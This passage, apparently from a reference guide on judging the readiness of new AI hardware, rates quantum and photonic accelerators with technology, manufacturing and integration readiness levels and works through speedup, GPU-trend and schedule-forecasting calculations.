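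Even without the loading problem, a quantum computer needs a large mathematical advantage to make up for its slow operations. Some quantum algorithms search *N* possibilities in about √*N* steps, while a conventional computer needs about *N*. Suppose a quantum step takes 1 microsecond and a GPU performs 10¹⁵ steps per second. The two finish at the same time when

√*N* × 10⁻⁶ = *N* × 10⁻¹⁵

The solution is *N* = 10¹⁸, where both computers take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The GPU is faster on anything smaller. Against a thousand GPUs, the quantum computer would be faster only on problems that take more than 11 days. This kind of speedup might help with a very long optimization problem, but a chatbot has to produce each token in a fraction of a second.

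Some quantum algorithms, including those for factoring and for simulating certain molecules, have much larger advantages, but nobody has demonstrated a comparable advantage for commercial AI. Gartner (2026) stated in August that no peer-reviewed result shows a quantum advantage on a production AI workload. CSIS reports that quantum machine learning has no commercial applications yet.

Gartner rules out large-scale enterprise AI on quantum hardware by 2028 and expects fault-tolerant quantum computing for AI to remain in research and development through 2030, because the machines will have too few logical qubits to run complete AI algorithms economically. The forecast is an opinion, but the claim that no peer-reviewed work has shown a quantum advantage for AI is factual, and a single published counterexample could disprove it.

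Gartner's forecast doesn't conflict with DARPA's estimate, because DARPA asks about any valuable use by 2033, while the forecast concerns AI and ends in 2030. Even some optimists expect quantum computers to work alongside AI hardware instead of replacing it. CSIS quotes former Intel chief executive Patrick Gelsinger, who expects a data center in 2030 to have separate areas for quantum computing, AI and general-purpose computing.

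Gartner also warns that vendors use "quantum AI" for products that do not depend on quantum hardware. "Quantum-inspired" programs use mathematical ideas from quantum physics but run on ordinary chips, so their success is not evidence that a quantum computer is ready. Hybrid systems use a quantum processor, typically for a small part of a conventional calculation. An assessor should ask how much worse the result would be if a GPU did that part too.

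The best argument that quantum computers could matter for frontier AI concerns training. In *Nature Communications* in 2024, Junyu Liu and colleagues proposed a quantum algorithm for gradient descent, the process by which neural networks learn by adjusting their weights step by step. The algorithm's running time grows very slowly with the number of weights, so its advantage would increase as models got larger. The proposal also reduces the loading problem by using sparse models, in which most weights are zero, so the quantum computer has fewer numbers to load.

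However, besides sparsity, the algorithm needs small disturbances to die out as training proceeds. Its running time also grows with the square of the number of training steps, which is a disadvantage for long training runs. The researchers used ordinary computers to examine models with 7 million to 103 million weights and found that a quantum advantage might be possible early in training. They did not train a large model on a quantum computer. Their work justifies further study, but it does not show that a frontier developer would save time or money.

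Another argument is that quantum computers can learn from data that is already quantum, so no one has to load a large classical file. In *Science* in 2022, Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues reported experiments with up to 40 qubits in which a quantum computer learned about physical systems from far fewer measurements than conventional methods need. This could make quantum computers valuable to physicists and chemists, but frontier language models learn mainly from text, images and computer code.

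Someone may also discover a much better algorithm. CSIS notes that AI may help design quantum algorithms and hardware, so progress could be faster than past experience suggests. A new algorithm could quickly change expectations about quantum AI, but engineers would still have to build a machine large and reliable enough to run it.

### Niche and frontier ratings for quantum computers

For a frontier rating, the critical technologies include everything a quantum computer would need to serve a large AI model. The levels below and the overall ratings that follow are this reference's own judgments, based on public information available in early December 2026. Each level reflects the best evidence from any developer, although no single machine combines all of these results.

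| Critical technology | Best evidence | TRL |
|---|---|---|
| Error-corrected qubits | Google's logical qubits have lower error rates than its best physical ones | 4 |
| Operations on logical qubits | Machines based on ions and neutral atoms have run small algorithms on encoded qubits | 4 |
| Links between quantum processors | Laboratories have connected small prototype networks | 3 |
| Memory for loading data | Researchers have designs for QRAM, but no memory close to the required size | 2 |
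| AI algorithms and software | Researchers have proposed algorithms that could give an advantage under restrictive conditions | 2 |

The weakest parts limit the frontier rating to 2. Researchers have run very small machine-learning programs on quantum processors, but those programs did not test the critical function of loading a large amount of model data and processing it with a useful advantage. They could justify a 3 only on a generous reading. Better qubits alone would not raise the rating, so Google's processor and Rigetti's computer have the same frontier rating despite their different strengths.

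The table rates Rigetti's computer for research and teaching, at an assumed production rate of a few machines a year, and for frontier AI, at an assumed 100 fault-tolerant machines a year.

| Use | TRL | What limits the TRL | MRL | What limits the MRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and teaching | 7 | Physical qubits and their calibration | 5 | Assembly and calibration of complete machines |
| Serving a frontier model | 2 | Data loading and AI algorithms | 2 | A far larger machine that nobody has designed in full |

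The niche TRL is 7 because outside users can run their own programs on the machine. Level 9 would require at least a year of records showing that the machine works reliably for customers with no stake in Rigetti. Some competitors have a longer history, including IBM, which first put a quantum computer online in 2016. One of IBM's machines might rate 8 or 9 for the same use if it has good service records.

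The niche MRL is 5 because Rigetti makes its own chips. To reach level 6, the company would have to build complete machines in a production-relevant environment and compare their yield with its targets. Sales are limited evidence of production capacity. Atom Computing sold a quantum computer to the Nordic initiative QuNorth in 2025, but that sale does not show that it could produce machines in larger numbers.

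The frontier MRL is 2 because manufacturers would have to solve several problems that don't arise in small machines. Awschalom and colleagues report that current designs need one to three control channels per qubit. They also report that an ordinary dilution refrigerator, which cools superconducting qubits to near absolute zero, has room for about 1,000 to 10,000 qubits with their wiring. At 8,977 physical qubits per logical qubit, a machine with 1,000 logical qubits would fill roughly 900 to 9,000 refrigerators. Superconducting qubits also take up about 1 square millimeter each, so a million would need about a square meter of chip area.

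Standard chip factories' experience with silicon carries over only partly to quantum hardware. Some insulating materials they commonly use absorb too much microwave energy for superconducting qubits, and their optical components often lose too much light. Some parts are further along. Researchers have achieved 99 percent accuracy with pairs of silicon spin qubits made in an industrial-style 300-millimeter facility. That result could support a higher MRL for the qubits, but not for a complete computer with links, control electronics and QRAM.

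To reach a frontier TRL of 3, a developer could use error-corrected qubits to run a small but essential part of an AI model, starting from ordinary data. The developer would have to compare the total time, including loading the data and reading the answer, with that of a good GPU program. The small test would not have to beat the GPU, but its results would have to match a theory that predicts an advantage at larger sizes.

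Code breaking needs its own rating because it requires neither QRAM nor an AI algorithm. A machine could reach a high TRL for breaking encryption while its TRL for frontier AI stayed at 2. Code breaking is also one of the reasons governments restrict exports of advanced quantum computers.

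## Checking what a rating leaves out

The Intel 4004 of 1971, one of the first commercial microprocessors, had a high TRL for its time because it was a finished product with paying users. Awschalom and colleagues set it beside a recent GPU to show how little that level says about computing power:

| | Intel 4004 (1971) | NVIDIA Blackwell GPU (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 2,300 | 208 billion |
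| Clock speed | 750 kilohertz | 2 to 3 gigahertz |
| Speed | 50,000 to 100,000 instructions per second | 14 to 18 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second |

A GPU performs more than a hundred billion times as many operations per second as the 4004 did instructions, although an operation and an instruction are different units of work. The same caution applies to new hardware. Q.ANT's photonic card has a niche TRL of 7 and performs 8 billion operations per second, while a Blackwell GPU performs about two million times as many, although at lower precision.

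An assessor should therefore record performance on the reference task next to the TRL. The assessor should also check separately how well the parts work together, how hard the next step is, how much of the whole job the new chip speeds up, and how much GPUs will improve before the chip ships.

### Do the parts work together?

The weakest-part rule can miss problems that arise when engineers combine mature parts in a new way, as Verma and Allen point out in *A Sociotechnical Readiness Level Framework for the Development of Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (2024). Integration readiness levels (IRLs) rate the connection between two parts. Researchers at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed them in 2006, and others later revised them to resemble TRLs. The table paraphrases the version in GAO's guide and applies it to the link between the compiler and the optical array on the example card.

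| IRL | State of the connection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody plans to connect the parts | |
| 1 | Engineers have a general concept | The compiler will send weights to the array through a driver |
| 2 | They have specified the main inputs and outputs | They list the number formats and signals |
| 3 | They have designed the interface in detail | They document every command and error message |
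| 4 | The parts work together in a laboratory | The compiler runs a small network on a real array |
| 5 | They work together in a relevant environment | The same test succeeds on a realistic board at server temperatures |
| 6 | They work from end to end in a relevant environment | A whole model runs in a test server |
| 7 | An integrated prototype works in real or closely simulated use | Prototype cards handle live jobs |
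| 8 | The complete system passes its qualification tests | The final card and compiler pass together |
| 9 | The system has proved itself in use | Customers run their own models |

The card's link is at IRL 3, because the compiler has only ever controlled a simulated card.

A system can fail because its parts are poorly integrated, even when each part works well. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter partly because two separately evaluated technologies used different units, one metric and one English. In *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition*, Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues (2009) use an earlier version of the scale, in which level 6 includes labeling units of measurement. They report that the scale would have exposed weak integration in the orbiter and other space projects. But they already knew how those projects had turned out,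 so this is weak evidence that using the scale would have revealed the problems in time.

### Multiplying the levels

The same group combines TRLs and IRLs into a system readiness level (SRL). For the array (TRL 6), the compiler (TRL 4) and their link (IRL 3), the calculation has three steps:

1. Divide every level by 9, which gives 0.667 for the array, 0.444 for the compiler and 0.333 for the link.
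2. For each part, multiply the other part's TRL by the IRL, add the part's own TRL, and divide by 2. The array gets (0.667 + 0.333 × 0.444) / 2 = 0.407, and the compiler gets (0.444 + 0.333 × 0.667) / 2 = 0.333.
3. Average the two results, which gives an SRL of 0.37.

Sauser and colleagues match ranges of the score to phases of a weapons program. A score from 0.10 to 0.39 corresponds to concept refinement, 0.40 to 0.59 to technology development, 0.60 to 0.79 to system development, and 0.80 to 0.89 to production. The card would therefore still be in concept refinement.

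With only two parts, the formula simplifies to

SRL = (mean TRL) × (1 + IRL) / 2

where all levels are already divided by 9. The score thus contains a mean of the TRLs, with the faults of any such mean. It also limits the damage a bad link can do, because even an IRL of 1 cuts the score by less than half. Suppose the maker replaced both parts with an array and a compiler that had each reached TRL 9 in other products. If nobody had yet connected them, the IRL would stay at 3 but the SRL would rise to 0.67, which is in the range for system development.

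Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, objects to multiplying TRLs by IRLs because both are ranks, which give an order but no distances. A TRL of 8 times an IRL of 3 is 24, while a TRL of 5 times an IRL of 5 is 25, so the second combination scores higher. If NASA had numbered its eighth level 10 without changing the order of the levels, the first combination would score 30 and come out ahead. Kujawski (2013), in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, adds that several major defense programs adopted the score without adequately scrutinizing its mathematics.

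Kujawski's example has three technologies at TRLs 9, 6 and 6. The link between the first and second is at IRL 1, and the link between the second and third is at IRL 7. The SRL is 0.52, which suggests a system well into technology development even though the IRL 1 link has barely been defined. Adding a perfect link between the first and third technologies raises the SRL to 0.58 without improving the IRL 1 link.

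Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and Magnaye, who defend the SRL, concede in *Using a System Maturity Scale to Monitor and Evaluate the Development* that multiplication is not valid for ranks, that a less mature system can score higher than a more mature one, and that the SRLs of different systems are not comparable. They reply that people usefully put numbers on ranks elsewhere, for example when a university averages a student's grades. Kujawski answers that a grade average doesn't multiply grades, and that it lets a good result in one subject make up for a bad one in another, which is inappropriate for a critical technology.

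A second, practical defense comes from Sauser, who reports in *System Readiness Level* that programs tend to play down integration and so overestimate their maturity, and that rating each connection starts useful discussions. This is a good argument for IRLs, but a team can have those discussions without multiplying the ratings. Even Sauser and colleagues warn against judging a system by its SRL alone. In their example of a Navy system with 20 technologies, one technology at TRL 9 lagged a whole phase behind the system because both of its links were only at IRL 5.

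Kujawski proposes reporting the lowest TRL and the lowest IRL as a pair instead, which gives (6, 1) for the three-technology case and (4, 3) for the example card's array and compiler. *Mathematical properties of System Readiness Levels* (McConkie, Mazzuchi and colleagues, 2013) discusses a more formal approach, tropical algebra, which also relies on minimums. The pair is enough for most assessors, provided they name the weakest part and the weakest link.

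A single link between two parts may still need several notes. In *The TRA Tool*, Popovich (2025) asks whether one number can represent an interface that crosses several engineering fields. The joint between the card's laser and its optical chip, for example, has to carry light, tolerate heat and stay aligned, and it could pass a test of one of these requirements while failing a test of another.

### How hard is the next step?

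A TRL does not show how difficult the next test will be. El-Khoury and Kenley (2014), in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, analyze the histories of 19 NASA aeronautical technologies. The step from TRL 4 to TRL 5 took between 0.2 and 4 years. The sample includes only technologies that eventually reached level 6 or 9, so it leaves out any that never advanced past level 4.

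John Mankins, who wrote the standard account of TRLs, proposed a companion scale for this purpose. Mankins (1998), in *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty*, defines five grades:

| Grade | Expected difficulty | Chance of success with normal effort | Approaches to fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Very low | 99% | One, for a short time |
| II | Moderate | 90% | One, early enough to try another if it fails |
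| III | High | 80% | At least two |
| IV | Very high | 50% | Several, with time to change the whole system concept |
| V | Needs a fundamental breakthrough | 10 to 20% | Basic research first |

The percentages are round numbers based on judgment, but they show why the number of approaches matters. If two independent approaches each have a 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5², or 75 percent. But if a device needs three separate advances and each has an 80 percent chance, the chance of getting all three is 0.8³, or about 51 percent. Three grade III problems together are therefore about as risky as one grade IV problem.

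Two devices with a frontier TRL of 4 can differ greatly in how hard their next step is. The example card's next step is to run its compiler on a real board. Engineers have written compilers for many other accelerators, so grade II is reasonable. Q.ANT's card also has a frontier TRL of 4, but its optical chip and converters have to become thousands of times faster and far more efficient. Mankins's example of grade IV is a radio device whose frequency differs tenfold from that of existing devices and which relies on different physics. By that standard, Q.ANT's next step is at least grade IV. Both grades are this reference's own judgments.

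The advancement degree of difficulty covers the developers as well as the technology. In *Using the Advancement Degree of Difficulty (AD2) as an input*, Bilbro (2008) asks whether the team has the people, skills, tools and facilities for design, manufacturing, software, testing and operations. The answers determine a level from 1 to 9, with higher levels meaning more risk. At level 1, the item already exists and needs at most minor changes, and the risk is 0 percent. Level 3 is new development well within the team's experience, with a risk of 20 percent. At level 6, the team's experience is relevant to only some of the critical areas, and the risk is 50 percent. At level 9, the development is outside anyone's experience, and the risk is 90 percent.

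Suppose two startups have identical cards at the same TRL, but one employs experienced compiler engineers and the other employs only optics specialists. The difficulty of raising the TRL might be level 3 for the first and level 6 for the second. The second could lower its risk by hiring compiler engineers, without running any tests. NASA includes both measures in one assessment, first the TRL and then the difficulty of raising it.

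### How much of the job gets faster?

A chip that multiplies matrices 100 times as fast as a GPU does not make a language model run 100 times as fast, because the model also has to do other things. If the new chip takes over a fraction *f* of the original running time and does that part *k* times as fast, then

gain = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a job takes 100 seconds on a GPU, and the example card can do 60 seconds' worth of that work 100 times as fast. Those 60 seconds shrink to 0.6, but the other 40 remain, so the whole job takes 40.6 seconds and runs only about 2.5 times as fast as before.

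Improving the chip further would hardly help, as the table shows:

| Share sped up (*f*) | Gain if *k* = 10 | Gain if *k* = 100 | Limit for an infinitely fast chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

At a share of 0.6, making the new chip ten times faster raises overall speed by only about 13 percent. Raising the share from 0.6 to 0.9 adds far more. Developers may therefore gain more by moving another operation onto the chip, where possible, than by speeding up the operations already there.

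The formula leaves out any work the new chip creates, such as converting signals between light and electronics. If the conversions took another 10 seconds, the job would last 50.6 seconds and the gain would fall to 2.0. The formula also assumes that the two kinds of work happen one after the other, so the gain can be larger if they overlap.

To check a claim, an assessor should ask for a timed breakdown of the complete reference task on a current GPU. The share of time spent on the replaced operations varies with the model, the length of the input and the number of users served at once, so a figure from a small image classifier isn't enough. The same formula works for energy if *f* is the share of energy that the replaced operations used. Those operations may account for most of the time but little of the energy, or the reverse, so the two gains need separate calculations.

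### Will GPUs have caught up?

Developers usually compare a future product with a GPU on sale today. Suppose a new accelerator will ship in six years with 3 times the performance of today's GPUs. If GPU performance doubles every two years, GPUs will have 2³, or 8, times today's performance by then. The new accelerator will have 3/8, or about 38 percent, of the performance of the GPUs it competes with.

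In general, a device that is *a* times better than today's GPUs and ships in *t* years will have a relative performance of

*a* / *r*ᵗ

where *r* is the factor by which GPUs improve each year. The result depends heavily on *r*:

| Yearly improvement | Improvement over six years | Relative performance of the new device |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 times | 1.0 |
| 41% (doubling every two years) | 8 times | 0.38 |
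| 54% (long-run average for all processors) | 13 times | 0.23 |

The last row follows from a figure in Awschalom and colleagues' review, where they report that the cost of a computing operation has fallen by more than 14 orders of magnitude in 75 years. This trend is measured, but it covers everything from vacuum tubes to modern chips. For a real assessment, the rate should come from the latest measurements of data-center GPUs, in the unit that matters for the decision, such as cost or energy per token. The GPUs should be compared at the same accuracy, because part of a rise in advertised speed may come from using numbers with fewer bits, which helps only if the model tolerates them.

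The table also shows that the new device keeps its lead only if GPUs improve by less than 20 percent a year. If GPUs improve twofold every two years, a threefold lead lasts about 3.2 years, so a manufacturing delay could remove it even if the technology worked perfectly.

A device that works alongside GPUs loses less of its advantage when GPUs improve, because part of its own system improves too. The example card handles 60 percent of the job 100 times as fast as today's GPU. If GPUs become 8 times as fast at everything, the card's advantage on its part falls to 12.5, but the GPUs beside it also do the remaining 40 percent 8 times as fast. The gain over a system of new GPUs alone is then 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/12.5), or 2.2, slightly below the original 2.5.

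Computing has become cheaper over the long run partly because new technologies replaced old ones, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Photonic or analog chips could be the next replacement, and their makers will also improve their designs over six years. But the comparison should use performance that the developer has measured or can justify in detail, with roadmap targets in a separate scenario.

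### Software and demand

Assessors often overlook software because hardware comes first in the plan. GAO's guide reproduces NASA's software levels, in which level 8 requires complete user and maintenance documentation and level 9, the highest, requires a team that keeps supporting the product. Assessors can check whether an outside programmer can run a new model on the hardware without the maker's help. If only the maker's engineers can do it, the number of customers cannot grow faster than that team.

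*A holistic framework for assessing the uptake potential* (van der Lee, Peters and colleagues, 2025) notes that even TRL 9 does not guarantee that industry or users will adopt a product. The US Department of Transportation is an exception because it checks for user adoption at level 9. Verma and Allen criticize a market readiness scale for considering usefulness to the consumer at its last level instead of its first. For AI hardware, an assessor can ask early which data center operators would buy the device, at what price, and instead of what. Repeat orders are the best evidence of demand, because a first order may be only a trial.

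### A form for recording the results

The form below lists each finding on its own line. The last column describes the example card, assuming its maker employs only optics specialists and expects to ship in six years.

| Item | What to record | Example card |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Device, version and date | Prototype photonic card, December 2026 |
| Reference task | Use, model and test environment | Serving a frontier model in a data center |
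| TRL | Lowest level and the part that limits it | 4, compiler |
| MRL | Lowest level, limiting thread and planned quantity | 4, process capability and control, 20,000 cards a year |
| Performance | Speed, energy and accuracy on the whole task, beside a named GPU | Unknown, because no complete model has run on a real card |
| Integration | Lowest IRL and the two parts involved | 3, compiler and optical array |
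| Next step | The test, its difficulty grade and the team's risk level | Run a complete model on a real board; grade II; level 6 |
| Share sped up | *f*, *k* and the gain for the whole system | 0.6, 100 and 2.5, all estimates |
| Future GPUs | Shipping date, GPU trend with its source, and gain by then | Six years; 8 times, assumed; 2.2 |
| Software | Who can run a new model without the maker's help | Nobody yet |
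| Demand | Orders, repeat orders and the product they replace | None |
| Evidence | Who measured each result, and where | The maker, except for an outside laboratory's test of the array |

Some researchers want to merge such lines. Van der Lee and colleagues, for instance, would integrate seven kinds of readiness, including legal and societal ones, into a single framework with a calculator. Covering more kinds of readiness is sensible, but a combined score would have the same problem as the SRL, since strong demand could hide a compiler that doesn't work. A table from DAU, the Pentagon's university for acquisition staff, is a better model because it rates technical difficulty, remaining risk and the time to the next TRL on separate lines.

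Separate lines are also easier to update. When a new generation of GPUs comes out, the assessor changes the performance comparison and the line on future GPUs, and the card's MRL stays at 4. If the maker hires compiler engineers, only the team's risk level changes until the next test.

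## Turning a rating into a range of dates

The example card has a frontier TRL of 4, and its maker expects to ship it in six years. Neither figure gives the chance that the card will be ready on time. An assessor can estimate that chance from how long other technologies took to get from TRL 4 to TRL 9 and how many never got there. This works only if readiness levels are related to later delays, and the evidence for that is weaker than the wide use of the scale suggests.

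### Do levels predict cost and delay?

The best-known evidence comes from GAO's 1999 report. The auditors asked the managers of 23 technologies what level each had reached when a product development program took it on. For four products, GAO could compare those levels with the results:

| Product | TRLs at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
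| Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition, a tank-seeking weapon | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

Four cases are weak evidence, because even if levels had nothing to do with overruns, the two products with the highest levels would be the two without overruns one time in six. The products also differ in other ways. Both overruns were in Army weapons programs, while the satellite and the car came from companies GAO had picked for their success at fast development. GAO says changes in the Comanche's scope, funding and pace also raised its cost. Even so, GAO's 2020 guide reprints the table and calls TRLs "reliable indicators" of a technology's eventual success.

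Comparing the Comanche's parts with each other is more informative, because they all belonged to the same troubled program. The engine and rotor started at level 5 and caused few problems. The infrared sensor and integrated avionics started at level 3, and ten years later neither had passed level 5. The sensor and avionics may have been harder to build, but the parts that would cause trouble could at least be identified by their low starting levels.

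A program can run on schedule even if its technology took many years to develop, as the Ford case shows. Ford decided to pursue voice controls in 1983, took them into the Jaguar program at TRL 8 in 1995, and sold them in 1999 models, 16 years after the decision. GAO records no delay because it starts counting in 1995.

Larger studies found the same pattern as GAO's, including the study of 62 defense programs in which those that started below level 7 ran 20 months late on average. Attempts to find an exact formula have been less successful. El-Khoury and Kenley report that several researchers fitted curves linking TRLs to overruns and found that the level explained about 90 percent of the variation. Among them, Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2008) related the average TRL of spacecraft programs to how far their schedules slipped. Edmund Conrow repeated their calculations with a correction for the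 small number of data points and got 52 percent and 2 percent. With another team's data, Conrow got 26 percent. A flexible curve can fit a few points closely by chance, so Conrow's lower figures are safer to use.

The number of levels remaining is also a poor measure of the time required. *Parametric Cost and Schedule Modeling for Early Technology Development* (Alexander, 2018) analyzed a NASA database of more than 2,900 technology projects. Average cost roughly tripled with each extra level a project gained, from about $5 million for one level to $117 million for four. Average duration, however, peaked at a gain of three levels and then fell, perhaps because the more ambitious projects had more money and staff. A forecaster therefore can't multiply the card's five remaining levels by a standard number of years.

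### How long the steps have taken

The most useful public histories come from a 1999 study for NASA, whose researchers asked agency staff how long 19 aeronautical technologies had spent at each level. Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley (2012), in *It's All Rocket Science*, reprint the results. The averages below are calculated from them:

| Step | Technologies | Mean (years) | Median (years) | Longest (years) |
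|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL 4 to 5 | 19 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4 |
| TRL 5 to 6 | 19 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 22 |
| TRL 6 to 7 | 12 | 2.1 | 1.25 | 8 |
| TRL 7 to 8 | 12 | 2.7 | 1.35 | 12 |
| TRL 8 to 9 | 12 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 11 |
| Sum | | 11.1 | 5.6 | |

The means are much higher than the medians because most steps were quick but a few took very long. The 22-year step belongs to the tiltrotor, the technology behind the V-22 Osprey aircraft. Without that step, the means add up to about 10 years.

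The 12 technologies with complete histories took a median of just under 10 years to go from TRL 4 to TRL 9. Their individual totals were 2, 3, 3.4, 4.9, 6.5, 9.5, 10, 12, 13, 14, 16 and 42 years. Adding the medians for each step gives only 5.6 years, which underestimates the typical total because most technologies had at least one slow step, but not always the same one. An electrical deicing system, for example, took a year for each of its first two steps and then six years for the third.

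El-Khoury and Kenley use the same histories to test GAO's advice to wait for level 7. They measure risk by the standard deviation of the time left until TRL 9, which describes how widely the technologies differed. It exceeds 10 years at every level up to 5 and falls to 5.6 years at level 6, so they conclude that the data strongly support GAO's advice. However, the sharp fall depends on the tiltrotor, which stayed at level 5 for decades. Without it, the standard deviation is 4.9 years at level 4, 4.6 at level 5 and 4.4 at level 6, so the histories don't show that level 6 is generally a turning point.

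The data also leave out failed technologies, and the dates come from memory. The original researchers smoothed some dates when people could not recall the details. One technology, a set of graphite-fiber engine bushings, is listed as spending exactly 1.9 years on each of its eight steps, which suggests that someone divided a total evenly.

El-Khoury and Kenley also used a second data set of 582 Army technologies, but its dates are projections from planning charts. They added random delays to make the projections more realistic and found that the steps still differed in length by more than chance would explain. This is a reason to treat the steps separately, though the projected dates don't measure how long the work actually took.

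Technologies that had moved quickly tended to keep doing so up to level 5. After level 6, early speed was almost no guide to later speed, possibly because a different organization often takes over at that point. El-Khoury and Kenley tried about a dozen forecasting methods on the NASA histories. The best one predicted each later step from the earlier ones and reduced the error by 15 percent compared with always guessing the median. Most of the other methods did better than the median in the early steps and worse in the later ones. The histories cover so few technologies that even the 15 percent may be luck, and the paper recommends relying on medians until someone has more data. If the card's maker reached TRL 4 unusually fast, that is a reason to expect a quick step to level 5 but not a quick finish.

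### A range for the example card

The 12 complete histories have a mean of 11.4 years and a standard deviation of 10.7. A lognormal distribution with both set to 11 years is a reasonable summary. In this distribution, the logarithm of the time follows the familiar bell curve, so the time can't be negative and a few cases take very long. According to El-Khoury and Kenley, Dubos and Saleh (2011) found that times between TRLs follow this pattern. With mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the calculation is

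*σ*² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²)

*μ* = ln *m* − *σ*²/2

chance of arriving within *t* years = Φ((ln *t* − *μ*)/*σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which spreadsheets provide. For *m* = *s* = 11, *σ* is 0.83 and *μ* is 2.05. The chance of reaching TRL 9 is then 30 percent within five years and 62 percent within ten. The histories themselves give similar shares, with 4 of 12 technologies arriving within five years and 7 within ten. But a sample of 12 is so small that the true five-year share could easily be anywhere from 14 to 61 percent.

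These figures assume that the card will eventually arrive. To allow for failure, the assessor multiplies them by the chance that it ever reaches TRL 9. Alexander offers a rough basis for that chance, since more than a third of the available records in the NASA database show no gain in TRL. If about two-thirds of projects succeed and the card needs two or three successful projects in a row, its chance is (2/3)² = 44 percent or (2/3)³ = 30 percent. The true chance could be higher because some failed projects get a second try, or lower because a startup can run out of money even when its tests succeed. An assumed chance of 40 percent is defensible, but so are quite different figures.

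If the card has a 40 percent chance of ever reaching TRL 9, it has a 12 percent chance of doing so by the end of 2031, a 15 percent chance by the manufacturer's six-year date, and a 25 percent chance by the end of 2036. The table varies both assumptions, keeping the standard deviation equal to the mean. Each cell gives the chance of reaching TRL 9 within five years, then within ten.

| Mean time from TRL 4 to TRL 9 | 20% ever arrive | 40% ever arrive | 70% ever arrive |
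|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 years | 12%, 17% | 25%, 35% | 43%, 61% |
| 11 years | 6%, 12% | 12%, 25% | 21%, 43% |
| 22 years | 2%, 6% | 3%, 12% | 6%, 21% |

A report on the card should give both the middle estimate, a 12 percent chance of arrival by the end of 2031, and the range under other assumptions, 2 to 43 percent. The chance that the card ever arrives matters as much as how soon it arrives, though developers' roadmaps usually discuss only the timing. Raising that chance from 20 to 40 percent doubles every figure, while halving the mean time roughly doubles the ten-year figure in the bottom row.

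If the card arrives, the middle 80 percent of the distribution runs from 2.7 to 22.6 years (2029 to 2049). The median is 7.8 years, and a long tail of late arrivals makes the mean later. An official who hears "about eight years" should therefore ask whether that is a median and how wide the range is.

Two further adjustments make the card's dates later. The first accounts for the number of parts. Metcalf, Schendt and Vera (2022), in *Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons*, estimated schedules from the TRL histories of about 400 weapon components. They found that the slowest 5 to 20 percent of components determine the delay, because a weapon isn't finished until its last component is ready. The same problem applies to the card on a smaller scale. If the packaging and the compiler each had a 60 percent chance of being ready within ten years, independently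 of each other, the chance that both would be ready would be 36 percent. Metcalf and colleagues also warn that their data make schedules look too short, because the easy components finish first and the hardest have no completed history.

The second adjustment is for production, because TRL 9 requires a proven card but not output of 20,000 a year. Suppose the factory needs two years after TRL 9 to reach that volume. The chance of full production is then 5 percent within five years and 21 percent within ten. Past MRLs may not help to improve the two-year assumption. When Metcalf and colleagues applied their method to MRLs, the levels did not determine the timeline. Factories had often tied the levels to program milestones, whether or not they could make the component. A maker could also save some of the two years by preparing its factory while the last tests are running.

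### Do aerospace histories fit chips?

Crépin and colleagues tested whether NASA's transition times apply in another industry. They converted maturity scores for equipment that processes nuclear materials into TRLs and found no significant difference from NASA's times for the periods they compared, which were only those from levels 5 and 6 to level 7. But they had tried 33 ways of converting the scores and chose one partly because it made the two sets of times most alike, so the test shows only that the times could be similar.

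GPS, which involves more electronics, took 10.6 years to get from TRL 4 to TRL 9, according to a timeline in Crépin and colleagues' conference slides on their study. This is close to the NASA mean, but GPS also had to wait for a whole constellation of satellites.

Chip industry technologies have often taken longer to develop. Awschalom and colleagues describe extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips. Serious work on its materials and optics began in the mid-1990s, and manufacturers first used it in production in 2019. Atomic layer deposition, which coats surfaces with very thin films, dates from the 1960s and 1970s but did not enter chip manufacturing until the 2000s. Silicon ring modulators, which some photonic processors use, first appeared about 20 years ago, and commercial foundries now build them into dense optical circuits.

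These cases are not a fair sample, because Awschalom and colleagues chose them to argue for patience and all of them succeeded. Their timelines also start before TRL 4. Lithography and deposition are ways of making chips that a whole industry had to adopt, whereas a card built in an existing foundry process is more like a new chip design, which can improve quickly. For example, Q.ANT's second-generation photonic card is 80 times as fast as its first. A mean of 5.5 to 11 years therefore seems reasonable for a photonic or analog chip that uses standard materials, and 22 years for one that depends on a film no foundry deposits. For quantum computers, which have a frontier TRL of 2, the method would give false precision, because past hardware tests cannot be used to predict when someone will discover a useful AI algorithm.

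All of NASA's histories also predate AI-assisted research. AI could save the most time on work done entirely on computers, such as writing the compiler, designing the optical circuits, simulating their errors and analyzing test data. That would help the example card, whose least mature part is its compiler. AI can do less to speed up physical processes. A foundry needs weeks or months to make a batch of wafers, and a 1,000-hour test takes six weeks. Better simulations might reduce the number of batches, and engineers can speed up some aging tests with heat, but they still have to check that the accelerated test predicts normal wear.

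If half of the 11 years is computer work and AI makes that half five times as fast, the mean time falls to 5.5/5 + 5.5 = 6.6 years. With the chance of eventual arrival still at 40 percent, the card's chance of arriving within five years rises from 12 to 21 percent, and its chance within ten years rises from 25 to 33 percent. Even if the computer work took no time at all, the mean would still be 5.5 years. The one-half share is an assumption, which an assessor could replace with figures from the developer's project records. AI might also raise the chance of eventual arrival by letting a team try more designs, though it would help the designers of rival GPUs too.

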